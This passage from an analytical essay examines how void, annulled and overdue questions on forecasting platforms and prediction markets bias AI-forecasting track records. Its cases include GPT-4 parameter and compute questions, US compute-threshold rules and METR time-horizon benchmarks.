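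Administrators can prevent some of these failures by clarifying a question while it is open. They prefer to do so early, because a late clarification can hurt the scores of people who relied on the old wording. For questions that could rank among the most important 1% on the site, Metaculus uses a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome. According to Gil, the drawback of any such arbiter is that forecasters may have to predict its judgement as well as the event.

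### Who gets the money

When a Metaculus question is annulled, forecasters lose only their time and the points they might have earned. The operator of a prediction market also has to decide what to do with the traders' stakes.

Manifold uses a play currency called mana. If a market resolves as N/A, Manifold cancels it and returns everyone's mana. Traders who sold shares at a profit have to give the profit back, even if they sold months ago, which can leave them with a negative balance. According to an earlier version of Manifold's documentation, the creator of any market could resolve it as N/A, but now only moderators and staff can. Creators still resolve their own markets in other cases, and they can choose a percentage instead of Yes or No if the event partly happened.

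On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody disputes the proposal within two hours, the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. After two disputes, people who hold tokens of UMA, a separate service for settling such claims, vote on the outcome. *Market Resolution*, by 0xkowloon, lists UMA's possible answers as yes, no, unknown and too early. Winning shares normally pay $1 and losing shares nothing, but Polymarket can split the payout between the two sides.

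The guide *Understanding P3* allows P3, the code for "unknown", only when objective information is lacking. A badly worded market should still resolve according to the facts, though traders sometimes get refunds. A market can't resolve as unknown before its deadline, because evidence for a Yes could still appear. An analyst who collects results before then will see markets that resolved Yes early but none that resolved as unknown.

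Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade with real money, leaves less room for void questions. Its rulebook (Kalshi, 2025) defines the outcome as Yes if the value meets the contract's criterion and No otherwise. Under one set of contract terms, for price indices, missing or incomplete data resolves to No. But if a golfer withdraws before the first round, a contract on whether that golfer will make the cut settles at the last fair price, as judged by Kalshi. If a formula in another contract requires dividing by zero, the payout goes to a review.

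When Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in 2026, Kalshi settled its market on him at the last price before his death, after about $21.7 million of trading. It then amended its rulebook to allow the same treatment whenever the main subject of a contract dies, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. On Polymarket, traders had wagered more than $115 million on whether Khamenei would be out of office by 28 February. Several days later they were still arguing about when the attack that killed him had happened, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026).

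Resolving doubtful questions to No keeps them in the track record, but it can record the wrong outcome. Gil describes a market on the exchange Tradesports about a North Korean missile launch. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. The market resolved to No, so scoring its forecasts would have penalised the traders who were right about the missile. The same could happen with a contract that relies on an AI company to announce its own failure.

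### The best forecast when some outcomes are void

Forecasters who want a good score should care about how often each outcome leads to a void question. Let $p$ be the true probability of Yes, let $a_1$ be the chance that the question is void if the answer is Yes, and let $a_0$ be the chance that it is void if the answer is No. Out of many such questions, a share $p(1-a_1)$ get a score as Yes and a share $(1-p)(1-a_0)$ get a score as No. The probability of Yes, given that the question gets a score, is therefore

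$$P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{scored}) = \frac{p(1-a_1)}{p(1-a_1) + (1-p)(1-a_0)}$$

Void questions don't affect anyone's score, so this is also the forecast with the best expected Brier score.

Suppose $p$ is 30%, and the platform voids 10% of the Yeses and half of the Noes. Then 27% of all the questions get a score as Yes and 35% as No, and the best forecast is 0.27/0.62, or about 44%. People who honestly say 30% average 0.264 on the scored questions, though they would have averaged 0.21 if every question had been scored. Here are some other combinations, all with a true probability of 30%:

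| Void if Yes | Void if No | Best forecast | Brier score of an honest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 10% | 50% | 44% | 0.264 |
| 50% | 10% | 19% | 0.167 |
| 0% | 90% | 81% | 0.414 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.490 |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of Yes among scored questions are the true odds multiplied by $(1-a_1)/(1-a_0)$. If both outcomes are equally likely to be void, this factor is 1 and forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs, even on a platform that voids half its questions. A low overall void rate doesn't guarantee an incentive to be honest, because the void questions could all be ones where the true outcome was No.

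In the essay *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the Manifold user dreev reached a similar rule of thumb, that N/A may be the fairest resolution if the ambiguity was equally likely to come up whatever the outcome. In the essay's example of a rigged market, the question is whether aliens will arrive by Christmas, and the creator bets everything on Yes. If no aliens arrive, the creator complains that the question never said whether "aliens" meant extraterrestrials and suggests refunding everyone.

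This market can only resolve as Yes or N/A, as in the last row of the table, so the formula gives 100% as the best forecast for any $p$ above zero. Someone who honestly forecasts a one-in-a-million chance of aliens can't gain anything, and will get the worst possible score if aliens turn up.

Some questions about AI have the opposite problem. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI" as an example of a market that can never be resolved, and Manifold leaves such markets out of its rankings. If the question had a deadline, it could resolve as No after that date, but nobody would be left to resolve it as Yes. With $a_1$ at 100%, the forecast that scores best is 0%, however large the danger. People who dismissed the risk would score well on such questions, and their track record could never show that they were wrong.

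Market prices follow the same formula if a void market refunds its traders. Someone who pays $x$ for a Yes share gains $1-x$ if the market resolves as Yes and loses $x$ if it resolves as No. The trader breaks even when $p(1-a_1)(1-x) = (1-p)(1-a_0)x$, and solving for $x$ gives the expression above. Other refund rules give other prices. With the same probabilities as before ($p$ at 30%, $a_1$ at 10% and $a_0$ at 50%), and ignoring fees and interest:

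| Treatment of a void market | Break-even price of a Yes share |
|---|---|
| Traders get their stakes back (Manifold) | 44 cents |
| Shares settle at the last price, if it has not moved (some Kalshi contracts) | 44 cents |
| Each side gets half (a 50–50 split on Polymarket) | 46 cents |
| The market resolves to No (Kalshi's missing-data rule) | 27 cents |

All four prices reflect the same 30% probability for the event. Void rates this high are unusual, but a reader comparing two platforms on a poorly specified AI question could mistake a difference in refund rules for a disagreement about AI.

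Traders can also influence whether a market is voided. A commenter under dreev's essay describes bettors who notice an ambiguity, say nothing and buy the side with the higher payoff. If the creator rules against them, they demand that the market resolve N/A. The chance of a void market then depends on which side loses and how loudly it complains. In the essay itself, dreev treats lobbying for an N/A resolution as a reason to be suspicious of that outcome.

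One remedy is to let people bet on the market being void. Gil reports that Augur, a decentralised prediction market, sells a contract that pays out if the question is invalid. Traders can buy it as insurance, and others can use its price to avoid badly written questions. Scammers exploited an older version of Augur by creating invalid questions on purpose. On Manifold, *Will Manifold implement N/A shares by EOY 2025?* put the chance of a similar scheme there at 7%. Even a reliable price would estimate only the overall chance of a void market, while the formula needs $a_1$ and $a_0$ separately.

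Metaculus also annuls some questions by design. In a conditional pair, one question might be whether a company will release a model if a certain law passes, and the other whether it will do so if the law doesn't pass. If the law passes, Metaculus annuls the second question and scores the first. This doesn't distort forecasters' incentives, because they were asked for a probability that assumes the condition. Analysts who want to know how often questions go wrong should leave these pairs out.

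Conditions that depend on the forecast itself cause more trouble. In dreev's essay, someone asks whether they would be happy with a virtual-reality headset, and promises to resolve the market N/A if its price leads them not to buy one. The price stays too high because a trader who expects them to regret the purchase has little reason to push it down. If the trader succeeds, the market is void and the trader earns nothing, but if the person buys the headset anyway and likes it, the trader loses money.

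### How often questions are void

About 8% of Metaculus questions have historically been annulled, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. At that rate, annulments have a limited effect on an average score. On a large set of questions that each have a true probability of 30%, a calibrated crowd would average a Brier score of 0.210. With 8% of the questions annulled, its average on the rest would be 0.220 if the annulled questions would all have resolved No, and 0.186 if they would all have resolved Yes. Both shifts are smaller than the 0.043 gap between the crowd and a constant 50% forecast in Metaculus's 2023 review.

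AI questions may well be void more often than average, since companies change what they publish and researchers change how they test, but Bosse and colleagues don't give a separate rate for them. The AI Digest survey for 2025 lost one of its 11 questions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 40%. Open Philanthropy's tournament doesn't provide a rate either, because some of the 42 questions that had no score by June 2023 were not due yet. If 20% of the questions in the 30% example were void, all of which would have resolved No, the calibrated crowd would average 0.24 and look almost no better than chance.

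Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch wanted to know whether language models could write better questions. They gave their system 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, with 500 revenue forecasts for large companies. Agents searched the web for related topics and drafted 14,073 questions with precise resolution criteria. Other agents then checked each draft and kept it only if they gave it the top ratings for quality and clarity and judged that another agent could "very certainly" resolve it. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions were left, about one draft in nine.

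The questions from Bosse and colleagues resolved between mid-October and the end of 2025. An expert forecaster carefully checked a random 100 of them and found that 3 should be annulled. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection, and in the other two the required source didn't publish the data. With a uniform prior, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions should be annulled, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

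They conclude that their system is better than Metaculus at writing resolvable questions. But the interval just includes Metaculus's 8%, and the comparison favours the generated questions because they all came due within about three months of being written. Many Metaculus questions run longer, which gives sources more time to disappear and assumptions to fail. Outside experts reviewed 149 of the generated questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

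An annulment rate also depends on the resolver. The automatic resolver that Bosse and colleagues built annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, or 0.3%. If 3.9% is right, about 58 questions needed annulment, and the resolver wrongly gave more than 50 of them a Yes or No. Three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro did most of the resolving and wouldn't have annulled any questions on their own. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed the source. A platform can therefore have a very low annulment rate because its questions are good or because its resolver fails to annul bad ones.

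The careless resolutions are probably concentrated among questions about inconspicuous events. Many questions resolve as No only if someone can establish that an event didn't happen. That is easy for an American attack on Greenland. It is much harder for a question on whether the US Treasury added at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because a search could miss the additions. The Gemini agents got that question wrong. An AI question about an obscure licence or a quiet change of company policy would pose the same problem.

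Screening like this reduces the number of void questions by removing doubtful ones before anyone can forecast them. The removed questions no longer count as annulments, but they are still missing from the track record. In the following made-up example, an organisation has 1,000 draft questions about AI. Of these, 700 ask for published numbers, have an expected Brier score of 0.10 and are void 3% of the time. The other 300 require judgement, have an expected score of 0.22 and are void 20% of the time. Strict screening keeps 600 of the first kind and 50 of the second:

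| | No screening | Strict screening |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000 | 650 |
| Void questions | 81 (8.1%) | 28 (4.3%) |
| Scored questions | 919 | 622 |
| Average Brier score | 0.131 | 0.108 |

The average over all 1,000 drafts would be 0.136. Screening roughly halves the void rate, but it also removes most of the hard questions, so the measured score goes from slightly too good to much too good. If the questions that need judgement were the easier ones, screening would make the crowd look worse instead. Either way, readers couldn't detect the change from the annulment rate.

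Bosse and colleagues' screening also removed questions that were too trivial to reward skill, so its overall effect on difficulty isn't known. Their questions were mostly about regulation, government, markets, diplomacy and court cases. None of the twelve topic groups was about AI, partly because the system started from general news. Bosse and colleagues suggest AI development as a subject for future question sets. Such a set would show whether nine in ten drafts about AI also fail the checks, and which checks they fail.

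### Questions that nobody resolves

An overdue question has a knowable answer but no score, because nobody has recorded the answer. The 2021 study of 259 AI questions on Metaculus had a backlog of overdue questions, possibly as many as 40, that one author promised to clear but didn't. Forty questions would be 15% of the set, almost twice Metaculus's historical annulment rate.

Yeses probably get resolved faster than Noes. If an AI system passes some test, the news reports it, and forecasters who expected it ask for their points. If the deadline passes and nothing happens, someone has to remember the question and check. The formula for void questions also applies here, with $a_1$ and $a_0$ as the shares of Yeses and Noes still unresolved. If 5% of the Yeses and 25% of the Noes are unresolved, events with a 30% chance seem to happen 35% of the time.

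A backlog of that size could have changed the study's result. The crowd's forecasts on 41 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI implied about 17.5 Yeses, but only 11 resolved Yes. If the overdue questions were 40 more of the same kind, with the same average forecast, the crowd would have expected 34.5 Yeses in total. That would have been about right if 23 or 24 of the overdue questions had resolved Yes. If most were Noes, which seems likelier, the crowd overestimated AI progress by more than the study found.

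Public questions on Metaculus can become overdue partly because only administrators can resolve them. Users who notice an overdue question can alert the administrators, at most once a week. The listed resolution date is sometimes approximate, so an analyst has to check the question's wording before calling it overdue.

Polymarket rewards people who propose the correct outcome, which gives strangers a reason to resolve a market promptly. An undisputed market there can settle in about two hours, but a disputed one can take days or weeks, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*. On Manifold, a closed market can wait for its creator to resolve it, and traders can't sell their shares in the meantime. Manifold advises creators to extend the closing date if no resolution is in sight. If an analyst keeps only questions whose closing date has passed,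 and uses the current date instead of the original, a question can drop out of the sample because it was hard to resolve.

Delay can also make a question harder to answer. One question in the study by Bosse and colleagues was whether a US government web page would list certain road-safety grants between mid-October and the end of December 2025. By January the current page could no longer settle this. One agent looked up archived copies from the right weeks, while the Gemini agent found a "last updated" date in the right period and did not check further. Public leaderboards for AI models change too, and if nobody has saved a copy from the deadline, an overdue question about one may end up ambiguous.

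An outside analyst can often still score an overdue question, unlike a void one, by looking up the answer. The expert who checked the 100 generated questions averaged 13 minutes per question with help from AI tools. At that speed, the 40 overdue AI questions would take about nine hours, though years-old questions would probably take longer.

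## Questions about model size after laboratories stopped publishing it

An analyst can look up the answer to an overdue question only if someone has published the answer. The leading AI companies largely stopped publishing the size of their models around 2023, while several forecasting questions about model size were still open.

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns during training. In 2020 this seemed a natural thing to forecast because it was a single number, developers usually announced it, and it had grown along with the models' abilities, from 117 million in OpenAI's GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). An unconfirmed figure of about 1.8 trillion parameters has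 circulated since, and Erdil (2024) uses it in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for Epoch AI.

The parameter count also became less informative. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each piece of text, so its active count is much smaller than its total. One trader commenting on Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have fewer parameters than GPT-4?* puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters in total and about 222 billion active.

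The best models then became smaller. By late 2024, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a better overall benchmark score than the original GPT-4. Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, though he warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. He thought companies wanted models that were cheap to run and had learned to train smaller ones on more data. He also gave an 80% probability that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, a forecast that nobody outside the companies can score with much confidence.

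### GPT-4's parameter count

On Metaculus, 110 forecasters answered *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* (2020). Their median was 3,596 billion parameters, and the middle half of the crowd's distribution ran from 1,445 to 8,909 billion. Forecasting closed in July 2021, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 1 January 2023.

GPT-4 came out ten weeks after the question resolved as ambiguous, so OpenAI's secrecy about the model was not the reason. Another Metaculus question, Matthew_Barnett's *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (2021), also resolved as ambiguous on 1 January 2023. Both questions probably required an announcement by the end of 2022. The crowd's median for the announcement was 21 August 2022, almost seven months too early. This may not count as a miss, because forecasters who knew about such a deadline may have given a date only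 for the case in which GPT-4 arrived before it.

A second question on the parameter count, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* (2022) by the user RyanBeck, opened on 29 December 2022, three days before the first was voided. GPT-4 arrived well within the new deadline, but OpenAI had still not published its size. The question resolved as ambiguous on 17 January 2025, this time probably because of the nondisclosure. The 70 forecasters had a median of 1,765 billion parameters, and Metaculus reported the middle half as 1,678 to 1,849 billion.

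If the 1.8 trillion figure is right, the first crowd's median was twice the true value, though the true value was between its lower and upper quartiles. The second crowd's median was off by only 2%. Its upper quartile was 10% above its lower one, whereas on the first question the upper quartile was six times the lower one. It's hard to see how outsiders could have worked out the size that precisely, so the second crowd was probably repeating the leaked figure.

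The log score shows how much credit they would have received. Let $L$ and $U$ be the ends of the question's range, and let $a$ and $b$ be the two neighbouring quartiles on either side of the true value. If the range is on a logarithmic scale, and the crowd's probability is spread evenly between $a$ and $b$ on that scale, the crowd's advantage over a flat forecast is

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.25\,\ln(U/L)}{\ln(b/a)}\right)$$

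The first question had a range of 175 billion to 50,000 billion parameters, so the crowd would have scored about 0.44. The second had a range of 175 billion to 10,000 billion, and the crowd's final forecast would have scored about 3.1. For comparison, the Metaculus prediction averaged 0.701 on the resolved questions in Open Philanthropy's AI tournament. Forecasters would have earned the better score mostly by reading the news, although their forecasts before the leak would have lowered the average over the question's lifetime.

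Leaving out both questions removes two apparent successes from the crowd's record. In Dillon's 2021 study, only 2 of 16 numeric AI results fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution. Adding these two would make that 4 of 18, still far below half. Only the first would be evidence of foresight, because its forecasting period closed 20 months before GPT-4's release.

This assumes the question is about total parameters. If 222 billion active parameters were the right count, the first crowd's median would be 16 times too high and the second's 8 times too high. Even if OpenAI had published both numbers, Metaculus could still have faced a dispute about which one to use.

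Polymarket had a similar problem with a simpler question. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reported that Polymarket opened a market on GPT-4's size about a month before the model came out, and that the market remained unresolved because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the number. Orrery's *The market moved*, a page from a site that tracks Polymarket prices, lists a market on whether GPT-4 has at least 500 billion parameters, to be settled by a consensus of credible reporting. The answer would be Yes by a wide margin under the leaked total but No under the active count. Orrery shows a price of 50 cents and no trading volume, which would fit a 50–50 settlement but could also fit an abandoned market.

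### GPT-4's training compute

Metaculus did score one question about GPT-4's training. Tamay's *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022) had 43 forecasters and a median forecast of $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute). It resolved in October 2023 at $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, so the median was too low by a factor of 1.6.

OpenAI had not published this number either. The question resolved to the same value as an estimate by Epoch AI, which based it on the training hardware and the length of the training run and labels it "low-precision". The question therefore probably survived because its criteria accepted an outside estimate. Manifold's later question *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, apparently by the same author, explicitly accepts one. It resolves to OpenAI's figure or, failing that, to the first credible estimate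 in a public database.

The crowd doesn't seem to have copied the estimate, since its median stayed well below it, although the estimate was available before the question resolved. Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), a question from May 2023, set its threshold at $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and described this as about 10% of GPT-4, so the estimate must have existed nearly five months before Metaculus used it.

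Matthew_Barnett's nearly identical question, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (2022), had 24 forecasters, and their median works out at $3.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate. When it had 21 forecasters, Metaculus put the upper quartile at $9.1 \times 10^{24}$, still less than half the estimate. The question resolved as ambiguous on 1 January 2025, so the track record includes the crowd's better forecast of GPT-4's compute but omits this worse one.

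Questions about parameter counts could still be scored when a developer announced the number. Metaculus' *How many parameters will the latest version of the Chinese Wu Dao*, for example, asked about what was then the largest known line of Chinese models. The crowd expected 4,431 billion parameters by 2024, but the question resolved at 1,750 billion, just below the crowd's lower quartile. The crowd's baseline score was −27.9, worse than a flat forecast would have received.

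If the unconfirmed figures are right, these are the results for all five questions:

| Question | Crowd's median | Actual or estimated value | Size of the miss | Scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 parameters (2020) | 3.6 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 2.0 times too high | No |
| GPT-4 parameters (2022) | 1.77 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 2% too low | No |
| GPT-4 compute (January 2022) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 times too low | Yes |
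| GPT-4 compute (November 2022) | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 times too low | No |
| Wu Dao parameters (2022) | 4.4 trillion | 1.75 trillion | 2.5 times too high | Yes |

The typical miss (the geometric mean) is a factor of 2.0 on the two scored questions and 2.2 on the three void ones, so leaving out the void questions hardly changes the average. But without the forecast that was probably made after the leak, the typical miss on the void questions is a factor of 3.3, and the track record overstates the crowd's accuracy. Five questions are too few to show which way the bias goes in general, especially since three of them are about the same model's training or size and come from the same year.

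Apart from the leaked figure, the crowds expected too many parameters and too little compute, a pattern only faintly visible in the scored questions alone. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the amount of training data, so forecasters may have underestimated how much data companies would use per parameter. Erdil describes this change in practice. In 2020 the best-known scaling laws (formulas for how performance improves with size, data and compute) favoured very large models, while a revised version published in 2022 favoured smaller models with more data.

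### A model with 100 trillion parameters

Matthew_Barnett's *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (2020) attracted 203 forecasters on Metaculus. It resolved Yes on 28 March 2022. The crowd's final forecast was 90%, which gives a Brier score of 0.01.

Whatever settled the question was not an early step towards GPT-4, which was released a year later and probably had less than a fiftieth as many parameters as the threshold required. The result therefore looks like faster progress than it probably was, since the threshold was more than 500 times the size of GPT-3. The question was presumably settled by a model that uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, because Metaculus' successor question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), keeps the same threshold and deadline but adds the word "dense", which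 excludes such designs.

The crowd once gave the dense version a 28% chance but had lowered that to 15% by late 2025. Laboratories had little commercial reason to build such a model. Erdil estimated that running one with about 100 trillion parameters might cost $3,000 per million output tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $60 for the original GPT-4.

A question about how many parameters a model has becomes void if nobody publishes the number, but a question about whether anyone will train a model above some size usually resolves No by default. It therefore stays in the track record, even if a company secretly trained such a model. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will train such a model, and a 50% chance that its developer would announce it, should forecast 10%.

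One trader on Manifold's *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists* pointed out that it should be easy to make a bad model of that size, given enough storage. Another argued that a model exists as soon as its parameters have starting values, before any training. The market's creator planned to use the best available estimates and poll researchers at the top AI labs if the companies kept their models' sizes secret.

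Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) avoids most of this problem. It covers only models whose parameters anyone can download and count, and it excludes useless ones, such as 100 trillion random numbers. When the market opened in November 2025, the largest eligible model was Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with one trillion parameters. The answer is easy to check, but a good score on this question would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting the size of closed models, such as those made by OpenAI or Anthropic.

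Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020) is still open and covers models trained before 2030. The crowd's estimate is about a quadrillion parameters, ten times the earlier threshold of 100 trillion. Erdil thought models with one to ten trillion parameters would outcompete models with 100 trillion by doing more computation per answer. If both forecasts are right, an experimental system of little practical use will determine the result.

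### A threshold for the US government to confirm

A question's resolution can also depend on an official body. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would conclude before 2026 that someone had trained a model with at least $10^{26}$ FLOP. The crowd forecast was 90% when Metaculus annulled the question, apparently in early 2025, well before its deadline.

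The probable reason, inferred from the timing, is a change of policy. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, according to *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, an analysis by the law firm Linklaters. The order had required AI developers to report information to the government. Without it, officials no longer had the same means of finding out how much compute a company had used.

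By September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 had used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, five times the threshold. If that estimate had counted under the criteria, the question would have resolved Yes and the 90% forecast would have scored 0.01. If the question had stayed open and the government had said nothing, it might have resolved No, for a score of 0.81. Added to the 64 binary AI questions in Metaculus's 2023 review, the first score would lower the crowd's average from 0.207 to 0.204, and the second would raise it to 0.216.

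Annulment also removed any reward for anticipating the policy change. A forecaster who had said 60% because a new president might scrap the reporting rules got the same result as one who had never considered that possibility.

### Relying on outside estimates

Newer questions often name Epoch AI as a source from the start. One is *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform run by the research organisation RAND. It asks whether anyone will train a model with at least $10^{27}$ FLOP before June 2027. A developer's own statement takes precedence over Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, the platform's staff will consult experts or other research organisations.

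This makes a void question much less likely, but forecasters now have to predict the estimate as well as the compute. Epoch AI rates its confidence in each estimate, but under the question's explicit rules, those ratings don't affect how it resolves. Suppose the errors in its estimates are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A model that used $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would then have about a 37% chance of receiving an estimate above $10^{27}$, which would resolve the question Yes.

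Some estimates also involve judgement. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said the model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be $8.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead listed it at $1.0 \times 10^{25}$, because the model's predecessor had used that much and Inflection-2.5 performed better. That decision would determine the outcome of a question with a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

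The RAND question has a less obvious weakness. If a company releases a model without stating its compute, the staff will wait for Epoch AI's estimate. If the model turns out to qualify, the question resolves as of the model's publication date, and later forecasts don't count. Forecasts made during the wait therefore count only if the model falls short, so forecasters can do best by assuming that it will.

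For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the new model qualifies and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that a later one will before the deadline. The honest forecast is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. But forecasts made during the wait are scored only if the new model doesn't qualify, so the forecast with the best expected score is 20%. A reader who checked the crowd's forecast during the wait could be badly misled.

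The rules also void the question if a model published before the question opened turns out to have already passed the threshold. This removes only cases in which the correct answer was already Yes. Forecasters should therefore give the probability that a model will qualify by the deadline, assuming that none had when the question opened.

### Markets that wait for disclosure

The Manifold market *Will GPT-4 be trained (roughly) compute-optimally using the best-known scaling laws*, on whether GPT-4's training made the best use of its compute, will be extended until the answer is known. Another market, on whether GPT-5 has fewer parameters than GPT-4, depends on two numbers that OpenAI hasn't published, and its creator has deleted their account. One of its 109 traders asked if they were right to assume that it would never resolve. Another wrote that they would create a related market if there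 were "any hope of learning param counts of these models anytime soon". Nondisclosure therefore prevents people from writing some questions, as well as from resolving others.

Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* allows the most time for disclosure. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but the market can resolve only on information from OpenAI, Microsoft, or their executives and relevant employees, given directly or through a journalist. If none appears, the creator will keep the market open until 2030, because OpenAI had already declined to share GPT-4's architecture and such details may take years to emerge. The creator also lets the official source decide how to count parameters in a mixture-of-experts model.

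The market stood at 93%, with 54 traders. The creator's comments suggest that it will resolve as N/A, with refunds, if the number never comes out. The price is then the probability that GPT-5 has more than a trillion parameters if an official source reveals its size, and this can differ a good deal from the plain probability. Suppose traders think there is an 80% chance that GPT-5 is that large. If they expect disclosure by 2030 with a probability of 30% for a larger model and 10% for a smaller one, the break-even price is

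$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 92\%$$

If the two disclosure rates were reversed, so that OpenAI was more likely to reveal a small number (perhaps to advertise the model's efficiency), the same belief would give a price of 57%.

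## Questions tied to benchmarks that are saturated, corrected or withdrawn

A benchmark can become too easy for the best models or turn out to contain errors, or the website that reports its results can shut down. A question that depends on such a benchmark may resolve on a number that means something different from what its forecasters expected, or it may never resolve.

### When the scale runs out

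METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person needs for various tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, then checks which of the tasks a model can do. To find the model's task-length horizon, it fits a curve for the probability that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

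Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

The estimate depends on having enough tasks near $h$. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), there are only about 230 tasks, and none is longer than 30 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, little data remains to locate the point where its curve crosses 50%. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

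People were already betting on values beyond that limit. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has 18 thresholds, 13 of them at 16 hours or more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the result for Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours". That settles the "more than 14 hours" threshold as Yes, but not the 18-hour threshold or, strictly speaking, even "more than 16".

Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* has one bucket for 16 to 24 hours and another for 24 hours or more, so a result of "at least 16 hours" would fit both. The market's creator warns that it may resolve N/A if METR stops publishing a headline result and METR's later tests are too different to compare.

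A commenter on that market took a rough poll of about a dozen METR staff on the 50% horizon at the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported something similar. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. They gave only about a 60% chance that the question would be resolvable, and another trader called the remaining 40% "pretty bad".

The 29% forecast applies only to cases where METR reports a number. If those are 60% of all cases, the chance of a reported horizon above 32 hours is about 17%. Nobody gave a figure for the other 40%. If the true horizon would exceed 32 hours in 29% of those cases too, the overall chance is 29%. But the main reason for METR to stop reporting was a shortage of long tasks, which matters most if models improve quickly. If that raises the share of unreported cases above 32 hours to 70%, the overall chance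 is 45%.

One METR staff member's forecast had the same gap. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and a 20th percentile of around 15 hours. The 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to bound accurately, though probably about 40 hours in reality. METR's tasks therefore could not test the top fifth of the forecast. The author made the forecast when the best measured horizon was about five hours, and decided within weeks that it had been too conservative.

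Questions about the 80% horizon should last longer, because they depend on shorter tasks. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the best public models at a bit over an hour on this measure, though it predicts that niche tasks will increasingly dominate the score. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* copies a Metaculus question on whether METR will estimate an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026. The market's probability was 79%, but one trader said they would bet on N/A because the 50% measure was about to fail and METR might not continue.

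That worry is reasonable, because both horizons come from the same curve. If $\beta$ is 0.6, roughly what recent results imply, an 80% horizon of three hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of 30 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, has also forecast METR's horizon, and the same shortage of long tasks could affect how its forecasts resolve.

### When the test changes

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted these curves. Its method had penalised steep curves, so all of them came out slightly too shallow. For strong models, this made the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons, so it could move the answers to two questions about the same model in opposite directions.

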